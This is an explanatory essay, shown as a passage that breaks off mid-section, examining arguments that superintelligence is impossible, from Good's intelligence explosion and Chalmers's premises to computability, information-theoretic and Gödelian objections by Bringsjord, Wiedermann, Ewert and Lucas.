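# Arguments that superintelligence is impossible, and the objection that speed is not intelligence

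## Superintelligence, takeoff and the kinds of impossibility

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Many sceptics answer that such machines are a long way off. A smaller group of computer scientists and philosophers argues that a machine more intelligent than people is impossible, either because mathematics rules it out or because the idea is confused. Some of them add that people who forecast a rapid rise in machine intelligence mistake fast computing for intelligence. Whether these sceptics are right depends largely on what exactly they call impossible and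 in what sense they mean the word.

### Human level and above

The usual reference point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. Researchers still disagree about how to measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and scores AI systems with adapted human psychometric tests. Two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 27% and 57%. Both did well where stored knowledge helps and badly at storing new long-term memories. A machine that improves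 this unevenly will be well above people at many things by the time it matches them in its weakest areas, so "human level" covers a wide range of ability.

Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and general wisdom among the fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

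Other definitions require more than Bostrom's. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggested that it should exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition without meeting either of these, so an argument that Chalmers's gap is impossible would not show that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is impossible.

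### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design a better machine than itself, and its successor could do the same. He concluded that the result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

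Chalmers turned this into an argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose which premise to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he defines as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

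1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, then absent defeaters AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

The time phrases are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion does not require a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent in days or months. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. If lacking the ability also counted as a defeater, the argument would be nearly trivial.

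The first premise rests mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will in time be able to emulate it. An emulation that behaves like a person would count as AI whether or not it is conscious, because he stipulates that behaviour alone determines what is intelligent for the purposes of the argument. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. He later gave this second argument a secondary role. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to his critics, he took seriously a worry raised by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck, and that anyone able to ask about it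 must live where that luck occurred.

Chalmers's second premise requires an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce genius babies. Nor is brain emulation, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more promising, because whoever finds a training procedure that reaches human level can then improve it or run it for longer.

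The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the third premise, whose weak spot Chalmers identifies as the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis does not have to hold forever for the conclusion to follow. If intelligence can be measured on a scale where percentages are meaningful, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough to produce more than a hundredfold gain.

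Chalmers's article drew 26 commentaries. By his count, about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of these, by Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky, engaged with his premises in detail. Bringsjord bases his objection on the claim that no machine can create a machine of a higher mathematical class.

### The speed explosion

A speed explosion is a runaway rise in processing speed, in which faster machines design faster hardware in ever less time. The machines need not become more intelligent. Chalmers quotes a version of the argument that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996 and no longer endorses. In his version, computing speed doubles every two years while human engineers do the work. If human-level machines replace the engineers, each doubling takes two *subjective* years, meaning two years of work at the machine's own pace. A machine that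 runs at twice human speed does two subjective years of work in one calendar year.

So the first doubling takes 2 calendar years, the next takes 1, and the ones after that take 0.5, 0.25 and so on. If the total is S, the terms after the first add up to S/2, so S = 2 + S/2 and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. After ten, the machines run about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and a day and a half remains. After twenty, they run about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. In the strict sense, a "singularity" is a point at which speed or intelligence becomes infinite. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word in 1983. Chalmers uses it more loosely, for an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

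Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already written the idea down as a pair of equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, machines included, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The community grows as fast as money can buy computing, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the community's size, *c*. Solomonoff set the constant *A* at 0.1733, which reproduces the halving of costs every four years that he saw in 1985. This gives d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*, where *R* is the rate of spending. Because growth depends on *c* squared, *c* reaches infinity at a finite date, about 4.6 years away if *R* is 1 and about 11 years if *R* is 0.1. Even cutting *R* to 0.01 only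 delays the date to 21.5 years. Strictly, the model describes an explosion in the number of researchers rather than in the speed of each one, but the feedback is the same.

Solomonoff did not believe growth would become infinite. He noted that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid as the date approaches, and he settled for growth by a factor of at least 100 in the eleven years. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves "singularity" for infinite change in finite time, which he expects the laws of physics to prevent, and uses "explosion" for any rapid increase. An earlier step in the argument is shakier: Yudkowsky's claim that computer power would double every two subjective years. Answering him on a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, objected that Yudkowsky had yet to argue for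 this claim and that computer power is not the same as smartness. The four-year total is the sum of a series that depends on the claim.

Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent. If each of the 49 generations of 10% needs two years of design work at a constant speed, the hundredfold gain takes 98 years, which is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense but not a sudden one. If speed also doubles with each generation, the same gain takes under four years. In this example, the doubling shortens the time without adding to the gain in intelligence, and it requires the last machines to run more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first.

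### Problems that no computer solves

Several of the impossibility arguments borrow results from the theory of computation. That theory is built on the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has a tape of squares as long as the work requires, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each symbol and each internal state of the machine, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With enough time and tape, the machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that an ordinary computer can, so it serves as the standard model of what algorithms can compute. A faster chip finishes the steps sooner, but it can't compute anything that a slower one with enough memory couldn't.

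There are well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose some program H did this correctly in every case. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of whatever H outputs. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever; if H outputs "loops", D stops. Either way H is wrong about D, so no such H can exist. Computer scientists call problems of this kind undecidable.

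The proof rules out a single method that works in *every* case. Many programs are easy to judge, and there are some that neither machines nor people can judge so far. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since the eighteenth century. Undecidability therefore makes machines inferior to people only if people can do what machines cannot.

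An intractable problem is solvable in principle, but the resources needed grow too fast with the problem's size for solving it to be practical. If the work doubles with every item added, a hundred items take about 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years. Doubling the computer's speed lets it handle only one more item in the same time. Perfect play in chess, generalized to boards of any size, provably has this kind of growth. Chess programs still beat every human player because beating people does not require perfect play.

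### What is impossible, and in what sense

The halting problem illustrates the strongest sense of "impossible". A program that solves it would be a contradiction, and no future discovery will help.

Physical impossibility is weaker, since it depends on the laws of nature being roughly what physicists think they are. Endless doubling of computer power is impossible in this sense, and Bostrom gives two reasons. A given volume with a given amount of energy can hold only so much information. And because nothing travels faster than light, the space available to an expanding civilisation grows no faster than the cube of elapsed time, which exponential growth must eventually overtake. These limits apply to machines in general, though, and Chalmers thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near them.

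The next strongest claim is intractability, which means that a solution may exist in principle but finding it exactly would take more computation than anyone could carry out. This leaves approximations and easy cases open. The weakest claim is that no known method works. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues described human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Setting a target doesn't mean reaching it, but a claim about known methods can become false whenever someone finds a new one.

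An impossibility proof applies only where its assumptions hold. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) catalogue more than forty results that bear on the field, and they judge some of the theorems too narrow, or too dependent on unstated assumptions, to apply widely. None of the results proves that human-level or superhuman AI cannot exist. Many of them limit what anyone can prove, predict or guarantee about a system. Brcic and Yampolskiy start by assuming that intelligent behaviour is computable.

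Critics also dispute different claims. One may deny that machines can reach human level, and another that they can exceed it. A third may accept both but deny runaway improvement, in which each generation of machines designs a better one and the process continues. A fourth may deny only that the improvement will be rapid. An argument against one of these claims is not necessarily an argument against the others. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, finding a new paradigm, combining many agents into a collective, and recursive self-improvement. Only the last depends on runaway improvement. Runaway improvement can also be slow, as the 98-year example shows, and improvement can be rapid without it if people keep spending much more on computers.

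Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, but they can make its third premise false without affecting the first two. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than the most intelligent human, its successor improves on it by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and the gain keeps halving. The product of 1.10, 1.05, 1.025 and so on approaches about 1.21 but never exceeds it. There is then no explosion and no AI++, however many generations follow, but there are still machines about a fifth more intelligent than any human. Real growth may not converge like this. Even if it did, Chalmers adds, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

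## The argument that no machine can build one of a higher class

Selmer Bringsjord, who directs a laboratory for AI and logic at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, called an intelligence explosion "a mathematical impossibility" in a 2022 podcast interview, Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*. In Good's scenario, each class of machines creates a smarter one. Bringsjord objects that "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level". He considers this an elementary fact about computation, one that Turing knew well.

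Bringsjord had already made the argument in 2012, in "Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle", his commentary on Chalmers's article. Chalmers summarises it in his reply with two labels: M2 for machines at the level of a Turing machine, and M3 for machines that can do what no Turing machine can. With an unstated step written in, the argument is:

1. Every AI system is in M2.
2. AI++ would have to be in M3.
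3. No machine in M2 can create a machine in M3.
4. Therefore no series of machines that starts from AI ever reaches AI++, and at least one of Chalmers's premises is false.

Step 2, which is unstated, equates being far more intelligent than people with belonging to a higher computational class. The conclusion does not follow without it. Bringsjord also makes a secondary argument that people are already in M3 and AI cannot reach that class. He has relied on Gödel's theorem for this argument.

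### The ladder of classes

A computational class is a set of machines that can solve the same range of problems when given unlimited time and memory. Finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and no tape, are in a lower class than Turing machines. A Turing machine can check both whether a row of brackets has an even length and whether the brackets pair up correctly when they may be nested to any depth. A finite automaton can check only the length, because checking the pairing requires counting without limit.

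The machines above the Turing machine are hypothetical. Bringsjord's example is the infinite-time Turing machine, which the mathematicians Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis described in 2000. It works like an ordinary Turing machine, except that it can keep running after infinitely many steps. To decide whether a program halts, it writes a 0 on a reserved square of its tape and runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes the 0 to a 1. After infinitely many steps it reads the square, and a 0 means the program runs for ever. Such a machine solves the halting problem for ordinary programs but not for machines of its own kind, so there is a further class above it.

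### Why no program can print a halting-solver

Step 3 is correct if "create" means "produce by computation alone", and the proof is short. Suppose that a program P, running with no outside help, eventually printed the code of a program Q that solved the halting problem. A programmer could then write a program R that does the following with any program and input:

1. Run P until it has printed Q.
2. Run Q on the given program and input.
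3. Output Q's answer.

R is an ordinary program, and it solves the halting problem. Since no ordinary program can do that, P cannot exist.

Adding generations does not help. If P printed a program that printed another program, and the thousandth in the series solved the halting problem, R could run the whole series and use the last program. Bringsjord says in the Mind Matters interview that limits on a class of machines would be meaningless if a machine could build one of a higher class. Any machine could then get round a limit by building a machine without it.

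The proof depends on P getting no help. Suppose a reliable outside source reveals how many programs on a list of a million eventually stop. That number fits into 20 bits. A simple program can run all million side by side until that many have stopped, then report that the rest never will. The wait might be extremely long, and the method covers only the programs on the list, so the simple program has not moved up a class. But with 20 bits from outside, it can correctly decide whether each of the million programs stops, including some cases it might never have settled alone.

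### Intelligence within one class

Chalmers rejects step 2 because two systems can belong to the same class and differ enormously in intelligence. If people are in M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of what M2 allows. Both AI+ and AI++ may therefore be in M2 too. Chalmers adds that if "intelligence" simply meant computational class, Bringsjord's conclusion would have no bearing on arguments about intelligence in anything like the ordinary sense.

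Two programs of the same class can differ greatly in how well they play chess. Suppose one picks a legal move at random, and a child who has just learned the rules can beat it. Another searches many moves ahead and judges the resulting positions with a well-tuned formula, and no living person will beat it. Both are ordinary programs, and neither can solve the halting problem. Even perfect play would not require a higher class, because chess has a finite number of positions and a finite automaton could look up the best move for each in a big enough table. A program can also build a better player than itself. One that searches four moves ahead can print a copy of itself that searches five, and the copy will usually play better.

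Bringsjord would say that chess is the wrong test. A diagram in *What Does Watson 2.0 Tell us About the Philosophy, Theory, & Future of AI?* (Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar G., 2013), the slides for a talk at Oxford, groups chess with swimming and locomotion as things animals do, and reserves processing beyond the "Turing Limit" for persons. But the point about tables holds for any test people could set, because for any finite list of questions with definite answers, some table contains all the answers. A person's whole working life, from exams to published discoveries, is also a finite record, and a difference in class need not show up in any finite record. Such a record does show how well a system performs with the time and memory it has, and two machines in M2 can differ in that as much as the two chess programs do.

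Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, reaches a conclusion close to Bringsjord's by a different argument. He argues that human-level intelligence has an upper bound, the class of problems that logicians call Σ₂. The halting problem is in the class below, Σ₁, because "this program stops" means "there is a step at which it stops", and anyone can check a given step. A Σ₂ problem has the form "there is a number such that, for all other numbers, some checkable condition holds", such as whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs. Some Σ₂ problems need resources that grow faster than any computable function, so Wiedermann concludes that even exponential growth in computing power cannot solve them or lead to superintelligence.

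People may fall well short of an upper bound on human intelligence. Nobody, for instance, can reliably decide for arbitrary programs whether they stop on finitely many inputs. If people are far below the bound, machines can be far above people and still be below it. For the argument to work, Wiedermann would have to show that people perform at or near the bound. Chalmers found the same gap in Bringsjord's argument.

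### A version without a jump in class

*Programmer* (Ewert, 2024), an extract from a 2023 book chapter, avoids this objection because its argument doesn't require the improved machine to belong to a higher class. Ewert considers partial halting detectors, programs that correctly judge whether some programs stop but cannot judge all of them. He claims that the only way to obtain an accurate partial detector is to use a more powerful one. If so, people can build only machines with weaker detectors than their own, and those machines can build only weaker ones still. He concludes that AI will never match people and that the singularity will not happen. He also concludes that the human mind must have come from a non-computational intelligence, not from natural selection.

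A simple detector shows that the claim is false as he states it. The detector runs any given program for up to 1,000 steps. If the program stops, the detector reports "stops". If the program's entire state, including memory, ever exactly matches its state at an earlier step, the program must repeat itself for ever, and the detector reports "runs for ever". Otherwise it reports "don't know", so it is never wrong.

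The detector can also be given an instruction to print a copy of itself with the limit doubled. The copy judges every program that the original could judge, as well as programs that stop between steps 1,001 and 2,000 and programs that take longer to repeat. It can print a better copy in turn, so each detector in the series is weaker than the one it builds. These detectors are poor models of an intelligence explosion, because they improve only by running programs for longer and none of them will judge every program. But they are a counterexample to Ewert's conclusion, which requires this kind of improvement to be impossible.

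### Machines that act on the physical world

Chalmers's second reply concerns step 3. Even if AI++ did have to be in M3, the theorem covers only cases where a machine creates another using its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. A machine that can observe and handle physical things could also create machines in other ways. If there are physical processes that no Turing machine can simulate, an AI in M2 might send computable instructions to a workshop to build a device that uses those processes.

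The proof about P, Q and R fails here. R worked because it could run whatever P printed. If P sends out instructions for assembling a physical device, R would have to simulate the device, and by assumption no program can do that. So R cannot be written, and the contradiction never arises.

A robot controlled by an ordinary program could build a device that goes beyond what the robot can compute, such as a detector that turns the timing of radioactive decays into digits. If that timing is truly random, as quantum physics implies, the sequence of digits, continued for ever, would almost certainly match the output of no program. This would not put the device in M3 in the sense Bringsjord needs, because a source of random digits does not let a computer solve the halting problem, which would require something much stranger in nature.

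Researchers disagree about whether the laws of physics allow M3 devices. Bringsjord and Michael Zenzen have defended the study of hypercomputation, which means computation beyond the Turing machine's limit, while the logician Martin Davis called hypercomputation a myth in the title of a 2004 paper. Neither answer helps Bringsjord much. If the laws of physics rule out M3 devices, then nothing physical is in M3, and every physical brain has the same limit as machines. If they allow M3 devices, then a machine with hands might build one. To keep step 3, Bringsjord would need a reason why AI systems in particular could not use processes that nature allows, and the theorem does not provide one.

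### The information bound

A related objection uses information theory instead of classes. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, analyses computational limits on programs that rewrite themselves. It seems that a program cannot output more information than it contains, so a machine would appear unable to improve itself by redesigning itself.

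The measure behind this claim is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of text or code *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. If a program *p* with no input prints *x*, then

*K*(*x*) ≤ length of *p* + *c*,

where *c* is a constant that depends on the choice of programming language. This follows almost directly from the definition, since *p* is itself a program that prints *x*.

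The same reasoning applies to a series of programs in which each prints its successor. Anyone who has the first program, P₁, and the number *n* can recover the *n*th program by running the series that far. Writing down *n* in a form that marks its own end takes about 2 log₂ *n* bits, so

*K*(P*ₙ*) ≤ *K*(P₁) + 2 log₂ *n* + *c*.

When *n* is one million, the middle term is about 40 bits, the size of a five-letter word in a computer file. A million generations of redesign in a closed box can therefore add almost nothing to the information in the first program.

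The bound is correct, but it does not limit skill. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a Kolmogorov complexity of nearly a million bits, yet it is useless. A program that plays perfect chess can be quite short, because it needs only the rules and an instruction to examine every possible continuation. It would take far too long to choose a move, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time. A practical player is good mostly because it has useful results available when it has to move, and a short program can compute those results.

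A small learning program shows how. Two players take turns to remove one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The program keeps a table with an entry for each pile size from 0 to 21, to record whether the player about to move is going to win or lose with best play. At first the only entry is for an empty pile, which it marks "lost", since the opponent has just taken the last stone. The program then plays practice games against itself, choosing its moves with a fixed formula that imitates chance. Each time it comes to a pile without an entry, it applies two rules:

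1. If some legal move leaves a pile marked "lost", mark this pile "won".
2. If every legal move leaves a pile marked "won", mark this pile "lost".

The program marks piles of 1, 2 and 3 as "won" the first time they come up, because the player can take everything. Once all three have entries, it marks 4 as "lost", since every move from 4 leaves one of them. Then it marks 5, 6 and 7 as "won", because a player can reduce each of them to 4. The table fills up until every multiple of four is "lost" and every other pile is "won".

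In a real game, the program leaves its opponent a pile marked "lost" in the table whenever it can, and otherwise moves at random. Suppose it moves first against a perfect opponent that takes one stone whenever it is in a losing position. Before practice, the program has to guess the right move five times in a row, with a one-in-three chance each time, so it wins one game in 243, compared with every game after practice.

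The information bound holds throughout, because anyone with the original program can regenerate the full table by running it. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore no greater than the length of that short program plus a constant. The program has gained no information in that sense, but it has gone from nearly always losing to always winning. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used self-play on a much larger scale to go from random moves to superhuman chess, given only the rules.

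The bound does limit what a closed program can find out. Such a program can work out who wins the stone game from each pile, because the rules settle that. But however much it computes, it cannot find out how a particular coin landed yesterday or what a new drug does to the liver, unless the answer follows from what it already contains. To surpass people in medicine or engineering, a machine must therefore get data from outside, as human scientists do. The bound then no longer applies in this form, because the data add information.

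### The charge of fideism

Bringsjord's other 2012 paper on the subject, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic," makes a more modest claim. He wrote it with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Fideism is the view that one should hold a belief despite having little or no evidence for it. The three compare the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, since both are weighty events, far off in time, that nobody can now see. They criticize the grounds for believing in the singularity, but say their conclusion does not imply that it won't happen.

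Bringsjord and his co-authors argue by elimination. They hold that belief in an event like the singularity is fideistic, or based on faith, unless it rests on direct perception or on a valid argument whose premises are at least probable. They accept that Good's argument, in Chalmers's version, is valid, so its success depends on its premises. They take "the singularity" to mean the arrival of vastly superhuman machines within a century. This is a bolder forecast than Chalmers's, whose range of "centuries" they set aside as too long for their purposes.

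They challenge the first premise, that people will create human-level AI, by describing a consistent scenario in which it is false. In this scenario, people are infinite-time Turing machines, AI systems are ordinary Turing machines, and the process of creating AI is also limited to what a Turing machine can compute, so AI never reaches human level. Since this is possible in principle, the premise is not certain, but neither is any other forecast. Vernor Vinge, in a reply printed after the chapter, says that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics.

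The three add that the premise is not even beyond reasonable doubt, because human minds might exceed the Turing limit. In *Will AI Succeed?*, his half of a planned debate book with Bringsjord, Rapaport (2022) argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, because computability is a logical or mathematical notion. If he is right, no list of AI's failures can show that people are above the limit.

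Such failures could still make human-level AI improbable in practice, and Bringsjord and his co-authors give an example. They write that no machine in 2012 could take a mathematical description of an arbitrary function on the whole numbers and write a program to compute it, even for functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes. They admit that this "isn't much of an argument", and it is now much weaker. No machine can do this for every function, because some functions have no program, but language models now routinely write the kind of programs set in beginners' classes. Bringsjord made a similar claim in the Mind Matters interview, saying that a machine given one sentence could "absolutely not" turn it into a coherent 500-word story without plagiarising, but current language models can. Both claims were that no known method worked, and they became outdated when new methods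 were developed.

Their more philosophical objection also depends on computational class. They argue that anyone who expects machines more intelligent than people must be able to say what the difference in intelligence is. They want it stated as a difference between the functions that people can compute and the functions that the machines can compute, and they report that nobody has done so. But by this standard nobody could say how Einstein's intelligence differed from an average person's either, unless the two belonged to different computational classes. Differences in intelligence are usually differences in what someone can work out with a limited brain in a limited time.

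The three expect the reply that superhuman machines will play better chess or solve more hard logical problems. They answer that an exhaustive method for playing perfect chess is already known, so if aliens arrived with hardware fast enough to run it, nobody ought to be very impressed. This is an early form of Bringsjord's later complaint about a "fetish" for computing speed. The complaint works against the aliens, who only run the exhaustive method quickly, but not against the chess program that beats every human. That program also beats a weaker one on the same computer with the same time per move, because it uses a better method.

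They also concede that one kind of superintelligence "is coherent, and may in fact even be likely to materialize". They expect that machines will soon be able to process in real time all the data needed to coordinate every vehicle on the planet, and in a footnote they imagine machines that read everyone's email and prevent crimes before they happen. They decline to call this ultraintelligence because it involves "no fundamentally new functionality" and the machines would be "just fast processors". Neither example is broad enough to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. But that definition doesn't require new functionality either, and a machine could meet it without computing any function outside M2.

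## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Bringsjord's secondary argument, that people already outrank every Turing machine, depends on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave this kind of argument its best-known form thirty years later, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas and Penrose both hold that mathematicians can recognise truths that a machine could never prove. If they are right, no program will ever match people completely.

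### What the theorem states

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, laid down so exactly that a program can check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the slightly stronger form that Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is:

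*For any consistent formal system that contains simple arithmetic, there is a statement of arithmetic that the system can neither prove nor disprove.*

Formal systems that don't meet the theorem's conditions may have no such gap. Koellner (2018) points out in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms. An inconsistent system also has no gap, but only because every statement follows from a contradiction.

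Gödel's proof constructs a statement G that is true but that the system F cannot prove if F is consistent. Consider a program that goes through F's proofs one by one and stops if it finds a proof of G. Gödel's technique allows G to be the statement that this program never stops. If F proved G, the program would find the proof and stop. F can verify any finite calculation, so it would also prove that the program stops, which contradicts G. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, the program never stops, and G is true.

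F can prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G" by the same reasoning. If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A person who claims to do better than F therefore needs to know that F is consistent, which F cannot prove. Most of the dispute is about how anyone could know that F is consistent.

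### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues against anyone who puts forward a particular machine as a complete model of the mind.

1. A machine has a definite number of basic operations and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. Minds can do arithmetic, so F must contain arithmetic.
3. If F is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
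4. A person can see that G is true.
5. So the machine cannot do everything a mind can do, and the same goes for any other machine.

Step 4 requires the person to know that F is consistent. Lucas admits that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency, and that the most anyone can say is that the machine is consistent if we are. But he thinks people may reasonably assert their own consistency, because they drop contradictions when they find them and because thinking would be impossible without that assumption.

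His conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. He allows that a machine might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he calls the question it cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". He argues only that minds and machines are different, not that minds are better. He even accepts that people might one day make a mind out of valves and relays, though he would not call it a machine. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires superiority in practically every field rather than in all of them.

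### Adding the missing sentence

An obvious response is to give the machine G as an extra axiom. The enlarged system proves G in one line. But it is a different system with its own Gödel sentence, G₁, and adding G₁ produces a third system with a sentence G₂. A program can add the whole infinite series of these sentences. Since a finite rule generates the series, the result is still a formal system, and it has another Gödel sentence. Lucas concludes that the mind "always has the last word".

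Turing had already remarked in 1950 that nobody can win such a triumph over all machines at once, only over one machine at a time. Lucas replies that he doesn't need to beat them all at once. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and he then finds its weak spot.

But people may not be able to continue the process indefinitely either. To go on past the infinite series, a person or machine needs names for larger and larger infinite stages. No program can generate all the legitimate names, and nobody has shown that people can recognise them all. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, suggests that we may eventually reach a step just complex enough to be beyond us, as one would expect if people were machines.

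In 1962, C. H. Whiteley turned Lucas's argument against him with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts. If Lucas asserts the sentence, he is inconsistent. If he can't consistently assert it, the sentence is true and he has missed a truth that a machine could easily print, but it would be odd to conclude from this that the machine has a mental power Lucas lacked.

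### Knowing that a system is consistent

Adding axioms does not refute Lucas, since every new machine has a new gap. The more damaging replies concern step 4.

People have good reason to think some formal systems are consistent. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using methods from outside it. But a program working with the axioms of set theory can prove the same thing, so Gentzen's proof gives people an advantage only over machines limited to Peano arithmetic.

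For other systems, nobody knows whether the Gödel sentence is true. Suppose a machine reasons from the axioms of Peano arithmetic plus Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, the ordinary axioms can prove that it is one, and the machine's system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, the system is consistent. So anyone who could see that this machine's Gödel sentence is true would have settled Goldbach's conjecture. Step 4 is therefore false as a general claim about what people can now see.

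A system that captured a human mind would be far harder to assess. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that it might be so complex that people could never construct its Gödel sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. Even if they helped him construct the sentence, he would still need a reason to believe it.

A person might argue that F is consistent without examining it, on the grounds that F is supposed to be their own mind and they are consistent. Chalmers says this requires people to know that they are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, and also to know that F captures their reasoning. He finds the second requirement very implausible, since nobody can discover by introspection which formal system they are. A brain scan might reveal it, but the person would then be using outside information.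 A machine with the same information could also conclude that F is consistent, without contradiction, because Gödel's theorem limits only what F can prove from its own axioms and rules.

Koellner states as axioms the principles about machine proof, idealised human proof and truth that seem to cover everything Lucas and the early Penrose assume. Results by Reinhardt and Carlson show that nobody can prove from these axioms that the mind exceeds every machine, so repairing the argument will require a new assumption.

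### Whether people are consistent

Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Gödel's theorem would then not apply to them, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", because people, unlike a truly inconsistent machine, are not prepared to assert just any statement.

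He is right about that, but a contradiction can go unnoticed for years. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was part of common-sense thinking until it turned out to be inconsistent. The computer scientist Drew McDermott cites the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Heawood showed that it was wrong eleven years later.

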